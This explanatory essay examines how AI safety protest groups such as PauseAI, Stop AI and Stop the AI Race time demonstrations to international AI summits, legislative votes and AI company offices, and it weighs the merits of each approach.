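# AI safety protests timed to international summits and legislative votes

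## The summits, the bills and the groups that protest

Since 2023 a few campaign groups have held street protests about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of them want a pause in training more powerful models until developers can show that the models are safe, usually under an international agreement. The groups are small. One of their largest marches, in London in February 2026, drew an estimated 300 people at its peak, according to *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. With so few supporters, organisers have to choose carefully when and where to protest.

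Some groups hold summit protests, which coincide with or respond to the international AI summits. Some hold legislative protests, aimed at a parliament, a bill or an official who must sign or veto it. Others, often involving the same people, hold company-office protests outside the premises of AI developers. Summit and legislative protests both depend on a decision point, a date when governments are due to agree or vote on something. How much protesters can hope to change depends on how much is still undecided when they arrive.

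### The summit series

The British government hosted the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have since hosted later ones, and Switzerland is due to host the next in 2027.

| Summit | Dates | Host | Main text | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | No |
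| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | Statement of intent by 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement with 61 signatories | No |
| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | Declaration with 88 endorsers | No |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | None yet | Not yet known |

The figures for the first three come from *The AI Seoul Summit* and *France’s AI Action Summit*, two briefings by CSIS, a Washington think tank. No summit has produced a treaty. The UK government described the Bletchley Declaration as a commitment to collaborate further on a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The Paris statement referred to the results of Bletchley and Seoul as "voluntary commitments". The New Delhi text is also nonbinding, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026)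 notes, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contains no concrete commitments. A summit of this kind cannot order a company to stop training a model, and at best it produces a promise that a legislature then has to turn into law.

The summit series has no permanent institution behind it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes informal governance, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat. Campaigners therefore face new officials with new priorities each time. They also have fewer summits to protest at than they might have expected. After Bletchley, the participants wanted a summit every six months, but the interval has grown each time and will reach sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva.

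### How officials settle a summit text

Officials negotiate most of the wording before the leaders arrive. Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's opening day (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters), so the governments must have agreed on it before most of the sessions.

The drafting of the Paris summit statement is the best documented. A complete draft existed by 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit opened. Transformer's *Leaked* printed it in full and added that few people expected substantial revisions. On 4 February, Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, described shrinking ambitions on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance. On 7 February, EU delegations received the version "to be adopted", the Council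 of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It differs from the 30 January draft in one sentence, about the places where governments already discuss AI governance, and in a footnote limiting the statement to civilian uses of AI. The opening paragraph of the adopted statement, as the Prime Minister of Canada published it, also matches the draft except for small edits and the words "over 100 countries", which fill a blank.

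It was still unclear in Paris which countries would sign the declaration. Hürriyet Daily News' *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit* relayed media reports that neither Britain nor the United States would accept the text as it stood, and neither signed.

New Delhi is a partial exception. Observers expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, the closing day, but it came out late on Saturday. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's public broadcaster, is time-stamped 9:15 that evening. Presumably the wording or the list of endorsers was still changing as delegates went home.

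This gives people outside government a rough timetable. Months ahead, the agenda can still change and the host may ask for comments. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announces a series of "Road to Geneva" events and consultations open to civil society. Before the Paris summit, The Future Society, a governance think tank, received recommendations through a similar consultation. Its director, Nick Moës, told Transformer that the energy observatory in the draft statement matched those recommendations. The match is weak evidence that they influenced the draft. In the last few weeks, officials negotiate the wording in private, and the public sees it only if a draft leaks. In the last few days, a government can still decline to sign.

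By the day of a summit, civil society groups have very little access. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* reports that they could not attend on the day of the Prime Minister's speech in New Delhi, and describes a lasting disconnect between the government track and civil society across all the summits.

### How a bill moves

A bill gives outsiders more chances to influence it, and most of these have public dates. In California, for example, PauseAI US (described below) organised emails and calls to legislators during the hearings on SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law.

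After a member of either house introduces a bill, the legislature cannot act on it for 30 days, which the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* calls the public comment period. A policy committee then holds a hearing, where members of the public can testify, and can amend, pass or block the bill. If the bill would cost more than a fairly low threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly, between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Senate), the appropriations committee usually puts it on the "suspense file", which California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* calls a holding pen. Twice a year, the committees quickly announce the results for hundreds of suspended bills, and the chairs typically do not explain in public why a bill failed.

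Bills that clear committee go to a floor vote. An ordinary bill needs 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly or 21 of 40 in the Senate, and then it repeats the whole process in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote to concur. A bill that costs money, goes to one policy committee in each house and is amended in the second house faces eight decisions, the last of which is the governor's.

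The governor usually has 12 days to sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned, but SLO Chamber's *California's State Legislature* gives the limit as 30 days at the end of the two-year session. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, and has 60 days to do so according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. Overrides are extremely rare.

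As a bill advances, outsiders have fewer useful things to ask for. In committee, they can ask for a different clause. By the last floor vote, they can only ask legislators to vote yes or no, and after that the request is about whether one person signs the bill by a known deadline.

The European Union works differently, and its public votes tend to come late. The European Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must then agree on the same text. They do much of this in "trilogues", informal meetings of negotiators from all three institutions, after which each institution formally approves the deal. More than 85% of laws pass by the end of the first reading or the start of the second, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that 86% of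 proposals were adopted at first reading in 2019–2024 and attributes the speed to trilogues. A crowd outside the Parliament on the day of the final vote, much like a crowd outside a summit, has therefore often arrived after the negotiators have finished their work.

### The groups

**PauseAI Global.** Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. PauseAI's *About Us* gives its aim as pausing frontier AI development until people can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control, a demand directed mainly at governments. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose March 2023 open letter inspired the group's name.

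Joseph Miller directs **PauseAI UK**, which was a division of PauseAI Global until the organisation recently became a federation of separate legal entities. In its annual review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter calls for a global pause under an international AI Safety Agency, and it lobbies members of the UK Parliament for smaller measures such as a law on developers' liability. At the London march, PauseAI (2026) also asked chief executives to back a pause publicly, as a step towards binding international regulation.

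Holly Elmore founded and runs **PauseAI US**, which is independent of the PauseAI federation despite the shared name. The group wants a global treaty and federal and state safeguards, according to *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, so it targets elected officials. It rejects breaking the law as a tactic.

Two former PauseAI participants, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, started the San Francisco group **Stop AI** in 2024 after a dispute over civil disobedience, which they favoured. Stop AI removed both men in 2025. It demands that governments permanently ban smarter-than-human AI and destroy existing general-purpose models at or above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens its approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, two British climate groups known for disruptive protest.

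**Stop the AI Race** is a series of marches on AI companies in San Francisco, organised by the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi. Its call makes one demand, that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing if every other lab does the same. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi later announced a march ending at City Hall, where protesters would ask the mayor and the board of supervisors to enforce a pause within the city.

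Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set up the British group **Pull the Plug** in late 2025. It focuses on harms that AI already causes. On the sign-up page for its *March Against The Machines*, the group calls on the UK government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI whose decisions would be legally binding.

Groups do not always protest at the institutions they make demands of. Stop AI wants governments to act, but Valerie Sizemore, one of its five co-leaders, told Goldman that the group still focuses on protests at the headquarters of frontier labs.

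### What "timed to a summit" can mean

One way organisers use summit dates is to protest at the venue on the day, as PauseAI did at Bletchley Park in November 2023. This works only if the people they want to reach are there. At the Seoul summit in 2024, national leaders met by video link on 21 May, and only the ministers' meeting the next day took place in person.

They can also gather somewhere else on the day or just before it. Around 20 PauseAI supporters met in London's Parliament Square on the Sunday before the Paris summit opened, according to Jones in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*. EU delegations had received the text for adoption two days earlier. A protest that late could still press the British government on whether to sign, but it had little chance of changing the wording.

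Groups can also protest in the weeks before a summit, while officials are still drafting. PauseAI coordinated demonstrations across thirteen countries before the Seoul summit. An early protest takes place while more of the text can still change, but before most reporters arrive.

### Visibility and influence

A protest can succeed by gaining visibility or influence, which are easy to confuse. Visibility is how many people came and how much the press wrote. Influence means that the protest changed a decision. Establishing influence requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had protested, or if the protest had been held at another time or place.

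Visibility is the easier of the two to measure, though even head counts vary with who counts and when. Transformer puts the London march at 300 people at its peak, while Pull the Plug claims 500 over the whole day, including the indoor assembly afterwards. Anyone can check press coverage, and the march appeared in *The Independent*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *MIT Technology Review*.

Influence is much harder to establish, as an episode in PauseAI UK's annual review shows. In August 2025 the chapter published a letter from more than 60 British politicians criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later Google gave the institute early access to the next model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but Google may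 also have planned to give access anyway, or responded to the press report that broke the story.

PauseAI US argues that protests work by shifting the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public regards as reasonable, and that this shift in turn affects what elected officials think and do. If so, a protest could matter a good deal without changing the summit text or the vote it was timed to, because its effect would come later and through other people.

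## The case for protesting when governments are about to decide

PauseAI's case for protesting at summits and parliaments starts with competition. The company with the best model can charge far more than its rivals, and the country that leads gains economic and strategic power, so each has a motive to keep going even when its own people are worried. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* concludes that no local pause will happen, so the pause has to be international. Zack Davis, a former software engineer, made the same argument at a protest outside OpenAI in November 2026, saying that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does (Skai.gr, *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI*, 2026).

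On this view, protesters should target governments, preferably several together. PauseAI expects a small group of countries to start a treaty, usually at a summit, and others to join. Its *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* goes further, stating that "the only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit". It cites as precedents the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricted long-lasting toxic chemicals. Both show that governments can jointly restrict a profitable industry. They are weaker evidence for the importance of the summit itself, since negotiators finished the text of the Stockholm Convention in Johannesburg in December 2000, five months before governments signed it.

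PauseAI also wants to pursue a pause without a summit, by lobbying the companies behind AI chips and the governments with leverage over them. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so the whole industry would have to stop if any of the three did.

*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 funding appeal by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, argues that a treaty depends on political will at home in enough countries, including at least one with the standing to convene the others, as Britain did for Bletchley Park. A national law cannot stop an international race, but a vote on one shows how many legislators would back a government that signed a treaty. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to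 Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities, are now before lawmakers in the United States and Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back Alex Sobel's British bill, but the government declined, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

### A deadline and a news peg

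PauseAI lists a lack of urgency among the reasons why no pause exists. A summit gives volunteers a reason to turn up on a particular day, which a threat without a date does not. It also gives organisers a fixed date to plan around. PauseAI advises them to announce a protest on social media about two weeks ahead and again the day before, and to consider handing out flyers nearby exactly one week before.

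A shared date also helps groups in different countries work together. PauseAI's chapters chose the New Delhi summit for their first joint campaign. Twelve chapters took part, and supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries, according to da Rui and Fournes.

This favours summits only if the date brings out people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Organisers can also set a deadline themselves by announcing a protest. PauseAI's list of past protests has fourteen entries between May and November 2023, including two that were not officially its own. Only the last two entries fell within a month of the Bletchley Park summit.

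Organisers also want a news peg, a scheduled event that gives journalists a reason to cover a subject on a given day. In *Media Tips for Activist Groups* (2014), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, advises tying a pitch to an event in the news. It says this is probably the most effective way to get coverage, because reporters are often looking for ways to put an issue in context. In May 2024 the San Francisco broadcaster KQED published an article about a protest by only about a dozen people outside OpenAI's headquarters, and its opening sentence tied the protest to the coming summit in Seoul.

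Another reason small protests get press coverage, according to PauseAI, is that the subject is relatively new. Novelty wears off, so the group may need stronger news pegs over time. But EFF also counts events that activists organise themselves as news pegs, so campaigners do not have to wait for governments to set a date.

### The people in the room

A summit brings together people whom campaigners would otherwise have to reach one capital at a time. PauseAI said its May 2024 protests aimed to convince "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" going to Seoul to be the adults in the room, as quoted in DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models*. In a statement that KQED published, PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, said there were 22 of these ministers and that they alone had the power to stop the race.

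Twenty-two people are easier to influence than 22 governments, provided that they can commit their governments, are still undecided and notice the protest. It is doubtful that most ministers can commit their governments, since they travel with instructions agreed at home.

In November 2026 campaigners addressed only Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet on the 19th at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Five days earlier, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI with Stop the AI Race and asked the two presidents to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. Unlike the ministers in Seoul, Trump and Xi could plausibly end the AI race by agreeing to. Trump rejected global AI regulation that week, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

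### One demand for many cities

A shared date and demand make it possible to hold demonstrations in several cities under one call. Gordon (2024) reports in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* that the protests before the Seoul summit took place in countries as far apart as Norway, Brazil and Australia. For the Paris summit, PauseAI's *Next International Protest* listed eighteen cities, from Trondheim to Kinshasa, though two of them still had no details. A treaty suits this format because every government would have to join it, so people in Oslo and Melbourne can ask their own leaders for the same thing. People in Prague would have nothing to ask of their own leaders about a bill in Sacramento.

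Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" and cannot rally behind a hedged list of policies. In practice, the demand has changed from one decision to the next.

| Date | Decision point | Where people acted | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | At the venue | An immediate and indefinite pause |
| 13 May 2024 | Seoul summit | Thirteen countries | A freeze on new frontier models until companies allow thorough safety evaluations |
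| 7–11 February 2025 | Paris summit | Eighteen cities announced | Make safety the focus of the summit and work towards treaties |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | Online, by petition and email | Mandatory safety evaluations, oversight with real powers and binding commitments |
| 14 November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting | San Francisco, with marches announced in Paris, New York and Washington | A treaty banning superintelligence |

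The requests in PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* do not include a pause. It is sensible to ask delegates for something they might agree to. But a group that fits its demand to each summit partly lets the host decide what it campaigns for, and supporters who joined for a pause may wonder why it was left out.

### Showing officials that voters care

Da Rui and Fournes put most weight on what a politician can learn about her voters from a protest. They describe an imaginary member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and mostly believes it, but does nothing because no constituent has ever written to her about it. They say that a real member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 and asked for more public support.

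Supporters of these protests treat them as signals of how large and how serious the concerned public is. They draw on Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who held that movements get leaders' attention by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They also argue that politicians who raise an unfashionable worry and turn out to be wrong take the blame alone unless they have joined a visible movement.

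A volunteer for PauseAI Australia writes in the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that, at his first meeting with a politician's office, a staff member told him no constituent had ever raised AI. He found this implausible because he had seen surveys in which four fifths of people were concerned, but he later concluded that people can worry about an issue without contacting anyone.

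Timing matters to this argument because officials can act on the signal only when they have something to decide. PauseAI calls hundreds of citizens contacting their representatives before a summit "a political fact". But the officials must also answer to the protesters. A crowd in London may tell British ministers something about British voters, but it tells a Korean minister very little. The argument is therefore stronger for protests in the protesters' own capital than at a foreign venue, and for protests aimed at legislators with a vote coming up than at summit delegates.

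It also does not strictly require a protest, since emails from constituents give an office the same information and are easier to count. Bricmont's remark is weak evidence that a lack of public support is what holds politicians back, because a politician with no intention of acting could easily say the same thing to a visiting campaigner.

### Objections

A protest on the day of a summit may come too late, and PauseAI acknowledges this problem in its own calls to protest. In its call for Bletchley Park, PauseAI (2023) described the summit as a "golden opportunity", then quoted Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, who had already called a pause premature and said he did not expect "hard controls". In its call for Paris, PauseAI complained that the organisers had left very little time for safety on the agenda, and asked them to change it in the week of the summit.

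The usual reply is to protest earlier, but PauseAI's protests before Seoul came only eight days before the summit opened. If Seoul ran on the same timetable as Paris, where the text was nearly final eleven days ahead, they were too late to affect the wording. To shape an agenda, a protest would have to take place months ahead, when journalists have no event to cover and volunteers feel no deadline. It would then lose two of the main reasons for choosing a summit. Emails and petitions are probably better suited to that period. PauseAI can also reply that pressure at one summit may shape the next. Before Seoul, it published a suggested agenda that began with lessons on AI for the delegates and ended with treaty negotiations. But each new host starts afresh, so this approach is unlikely to work.

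Security is a more practical problem, because delegates may pass through a cordon without seeing the protesters outside it. Organisers can answer that cameras matter more than delegates, and PauseAI advises them to take close-up pictures against a relevant background such as a government building. This answer is reasonable if the aim is press coverage, but it doesn't help protesters confront decision-makers in person.

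Summits also produce other news that competes with protests for coverage. Even eight days before the Seoul summit, OpenAI unveiled a new model by livestream on the same morning as the protest outside its office, and KQED put the launch first in its headline. One way around this is to seek local coverage. PauseAI's *Writing Press Releases for Protests* recommends naming the town in the first paragraph of a release for a small local paper. A newspaper in Trondheim is unlikely to send a reporter to a summit in Paris, but it might cover residents protesting about it.

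Another objection is that the crowds are small. About 20 people stood outside the British technology ministry on 13 May 2024, according to Gordon. If a protest shows officials how many voters care, an official who saw that crowd could reasonably have concluded that few did. PauseAI tells organisers that even a one-person protest can have a big impact if the media cover it, and suggests cropping photographs so that the crowd looks fuller. That may work on newspaper readers, but not on officials who see the crowd for themselves. A better reply is that the crowds are growing. Only a handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest in May 2023, and Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports that hundreds marched in London in November 2026. That is still not many in a city of about nine million. Campaigners can also argue that protesters show more commitment than people who sign a petition,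 since giving up a Saturday takes more effort, but it is hard to know how much officials allow for that.

PauseAI agrees with its critics that summit pledges are not binding, and on its New Delhi page it calls them "voluntary, vague, and unenforceable". But it argues that weak agreements can lead to stronger ones, and it described the Bletchley Declaration as an important first step. The Future of Life Institute (2024) likewise hoped that the Seoul and Paris summits would help bring about an international agency on AI.

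A broken pledge can also be useful to campaigners. Companies agreed to safety commitments at the Seoul summit, and PauseAI later called a protest to hold Google DeepMind to account for "broken promises". For the New Delhi summit, it planned to publish how many people had taken part and, if the summit achieved nothing, to make clear that citizens had warned their governments. Both replies give campaigners a reason to care about summits, but the pressure comes after the summit and in another place. A bill is a better target for campaigners who want a binding result from the decision itself.

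A commenter on the LessWrong forum relayed a different worry, which he did not fully share, that campaigners may build support for a treaty and then lose control of its contents. AI companies could, for example, form a consortium, win an exemption for their own "safety research" and use the rules to shut out competitors. PauseAI's side replied that tampering is easy to spot if the demand is clear enough, and that allied policy groups can draft proposals with such loopholes in mind. That helps only if somebody sees the draft in time. When officials negotiate in private, protesters calling for a treaty can't object to specific clauses because they haven't read them.

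### Choosing between the venue, the capital and many cities

PauseAI puts less emphasis on dates in its advice to organisers than on its summit pages. It tells organisers to choose a place that matches the message, such as a parliament, a ministry or a company's headquarters, and that people can reach easily. If the date is also relevant, "that's even better". It then advises them to decide on a clear request, ideally to a specific government or politician.

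A protest at the summit venue is most obviously connected to the event and has the best background for a photograph, but the host chooses the venue, often somewhere inconvenient. Bletchley Park is about 50 miles from London. Seoul and New Delhi were barely options for PauseAI, which still had no organised presence in Asia in mid-2026, according to da Rui and Fournes. The 2027 summit in Geneva will be much easier for PauseAI's European chapters.

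In a national capital, supporters are closer and the officials answer to them. Protesters can also ask for something more specific, such as signing a particular text or voting for a particular bill. They give up the chance to reach foreign delegates, whom they were unlikely to influence anyway.

Protesting in many cities lets the most people take part without travelling and gives each local paper its own story. But it also divides a small movement's volunteers, since every city needs a speaker, a photographer and someone to handle the press. PauseAI advises contacting journalists 24 to 48 hours ahead, sending the release one day before, and then calling to check that it arrived. It also warns against sending weak stories, because journalists stop opening emails from people who do. This is a lot of work for a small group, and da Rui and Fournes recall that in the early years a chapter could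 end because one or two volunteers got busy. They say other chapters can save effort by reusing a kit that the French chapter made from its campaign around the G7 summit.

Organisers can also respond to a summit without travelling to it, by marching to local sites that symbolise what is at stake. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* announced a march for 14 November 2026 from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese embassy, and on to the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The march addressed a meeting in Shenzhen, where foreign campaigners had no realistic prospect of marching.

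## The case for protesting at company offices

On 30 June 2025, PauseAI held its biggest protest up to then outside Google DeepMind's London office, although it had argued before the Seoul summit that a true pause could come only through a summit. At Seoul, Google had promised to test its models rigorously, to consider outside evaluators' findings where appropriate and to be open about any government role in the testing. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a testing report. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* (2025), the first report came almost a month later and did not mention external testing. On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers", but it did not name them and would not tell reporters whether any government had taken part.

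PauseAI still wanted a moratorium, but it asked Google for much less. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the group called on the company to define "deployment", set a timetable for its safety reports and name the agencies and outside testers involved with each model. PauseAI's main worry was that if companies could ignore their commitments while the risks were fairly low, nobody could expect to hold them to account once the systems became dangerous.

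A named company that has broken a promise makes a clearer story than a summit communiqué. Protesters acted out a courtroom scene outside Google's office, according to Briefly's *Protesters accuse Google of breaking its promises on AI safety*. It would be hard to stage a similar trial of a summit declaration. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, told the Islington Tribune (*Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*) that Google needed a reminder that people were paying attention "even if the politicians are letting things slide".

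PauseAI's first request was about the meaning of "deployment", presumably because a company can describe an early public release as something short of deployment. The protest still depended on a summit, because without one there would have been no promise to enforce.

### Decisions without a timetable

AI companies decide what to train, test and release throughout the year, while governments meet at a summit about once a year. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the month after the Paris summit. If PauseAI had waited for the next summit to protest about the release, it would have waited until February 2026.

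Companies can also change their own rules quickly, without a committee hearing or a floor vote. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. Michaël Trazzi and his group cited this decision when they called a march on three San Francisco companies for 21 March. In the same call, Stop The AI Race (2026) accused OpenAI of weakening its safety commitments as it restructured into a for-profit corporation.

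Unlike a bill, a change to a company's safety policy normally has no hearing date, and outsiders usually learn of it after the company has decided. Protesters at company offices therefore arrive late too, but a company can reverse its policy at any time, whereas governments are unlikely to reopen a declaration they have signed.

Protesters at a company's offices can also ask its leaders to act on a danger those leaders have already acknowledged, whereas a campaigner who visits a legislator has to start by showing that the danger is real. Trazzi told local reporters that "the lab CEOs themselves" say it is, Futurism reported, and PauseAI points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all signed a statement about severe risk to humanity.

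Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a treaty looks relatively unattainable, given America's reduced influence abroad and the industry's money. But AI companies are still businesses, it argues, and customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large corporations. A march uses little of this leverage unless it leads customers to cancel subscriptions or staff to press their managers.

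Stop AI has applied more direct pressure by blocking the doors of OpenAI, and one member told Democracy Now! about serving a sentence for it. This tactic requires a building where the research is done, and police would probably keep anyone who tried it at a summit well away from the delegates. But a handful of people in a doorway probably couldn't delay a company's research by much, since its staff can work elsewhere.

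### Staff, neighbourhoods and dates

Protests at company offices can reach the people who build the models. In September 2025 Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, in support of Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI, who was doing the same outside Anthropic. Trazzi argued at the time that many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start a debate inside the company. He believed that such employees and Amazon had been the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047, the Californian safety bill. Trazzi (2026) later reported in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* that DeepMind employees had supported his own protest internally.

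Employees can also join in. In *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, Mehta (2026) asked them to join a second San Francisco march, on 11 July. He argued that employees can say they build these systems, understand what the systems can do and still want to slow down, which nurses, artists and climate campaigners can't. He suggested that they come with colleagues, because if ten attend, the story is about employees rather than any one person. He also told them they would not be marching against their employer, which had already alluded to the idea of stopping the race.

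Some evidence suggests that staff are open to this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", later that month. But they addressed it to Washington and did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don’t want a pause". Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes an earlier protest about military AI outside OpenAI, where a handful of apparent employees went in and out "studiously avoiding eye contact".

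Organisers also have to choose between protesting when staff are at work and protesting at weekends, when most volunteers are free. The marches of March and July both took place on a Saturday, when few employees are at work. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at the March one, noticed that there weren't many people around, although those who were seemed supportive. Stop AI chose a better time to meet people leaving work for its July 2025 protest outside OpenAI. It was set for a Friday from 4:30 to 6:30 p.m., according to the group's press release (Stop AI, 2025).

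The offices are close enough together for one march to reach several companies. The London march of February 2026 passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google around King's Cross, Transformer reported. The first San Francisco march was scheduled to visit Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI within four hours, with speeches at each.

Krueger writes in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* (2026) that despite all the work on flyers and promotion, virtually everyone at the march had a personal connection to someone else who was going. If he is right, a small movement should hold its protests where its members and their friends live, which for AI safety largely means the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Krueger also noticed that the march drew people who had mostly stayed away from earlier protests, such as PauseAI's. He guesses that timing and branding both helped.

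Organisers can also choose the date of an office protest and postpone it if volunteers aren't ready, which they can't do with a summit. Stop The AI Race announced its second march for 27 June, then moved it by two weeks.

### What the marches ask for

During the hunger strike, Trazzi had already presented Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with a version of the marches' demand for a pause if the other labs pause too. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the strikes, objected that AI companies would not realistically give in to a few outsiders' demands. Trazzi replied that he was only asking Hassabis to make a statement, and that this was reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about safety.

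A chief executive can commit in an afternoon to stopping AI development if rivals agree to stop as well, while a Californian bill may have to survive eight separate decisions. The company gives up almost nothing at first, because it can continue until its rivals agree. Each commitment also puts pressure on chief executives who have not made one. In an early version of its March call, Stop The AI Race announced that "Demis has taken the first step" and that it was now the turn of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

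At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He said "I think so", according to an article by Robert Wright that *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes. This is weak evidence that the hunger strike outside his office worked. Hassabis added that he was already on record about what he would like to see, and that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration at this stage, so he might well have given the same answer without the strike. His answer also fell short of a commitment.

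The demand appeals to people who dislike vague protests. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined the July march, writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from one about AI being bad in general. He was impressed that the marchers had an actual objective which somebody "could conceivably" meet. According to the Transformer article, however, hedged demands of this kind "can only rally so many people". Krueger accepts that another message might resonate more, but he thinks this one could already attract many more people than it has.

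The demand does not fit Stop AI's aims at all, because the group wants a permanent ban and a company that offers to pause only until the others resume has not accepted one.

### Why the demand is conditional

The standard objection to protesting at companies is that no company can realistically stop alone, which is also PauseAI's argument for a treaty. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, rejected that excuse, responding to the employees' petition with "They could just stop", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. But a demand for one company to stop alone is very unlikely to succeed, and Trazzi avoids this problem by asking each company to pause on the condition that the others do too.

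Whether that works depends on what the companies want. Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do. If that is literally true, the promise is worthless, because a company would gain most from breaking it just when its rivals had stopped. The demand makes more sense if the companies are in an assurance game, in which each would prefer a general halt to winning the race but would rather race than be the only one to stop. A company would then have no reason to break its promise as long as it could see the others keeping theirs. The chief executives' warnings about extinction suggest that the companies are in an assurance game, but they have also weakened earlier commitments, which is at least as easy to explain if they are not.

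For a conditional pause to work, each company has to be able to check on the others. The early version of the March call mentioned independent auditors to ensure compliance. The Anthropic Institute, a research body within Anthropic, says in a passage Sloan quotes that a pause would need systems to verify that developers worldwide had stopped and that nobody could use it to secretly get ahead. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) quotes Trazzi as saying that once everyone agrees to the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI." But it is hard to see how protesters or companies could enforce it in China without governments.

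A chief executive can therefore promise a conditional pause while expecting never to carry it out, because if any one party refuses, none of them has to pause. That makes the promise easier to get but less valuable. The marchers are protesting because Google and Anthropic went back on earlier commitments, yet they are asking for another one that nobody could enforce in court.

The best reply is that the promise would help campaigners even if no company ever had to act on it. A chief executive who had made it could no longer tell legislators that the company must race because its rivals insist on racing. Krueger wants the companies to say they would gladly stop if governments solved the coordination problem, and PauseAI, at the London march, asked for public statements for a similar reason. On this view, a march on a company is partly preparation for lobbying a government.

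### From statements to commitments

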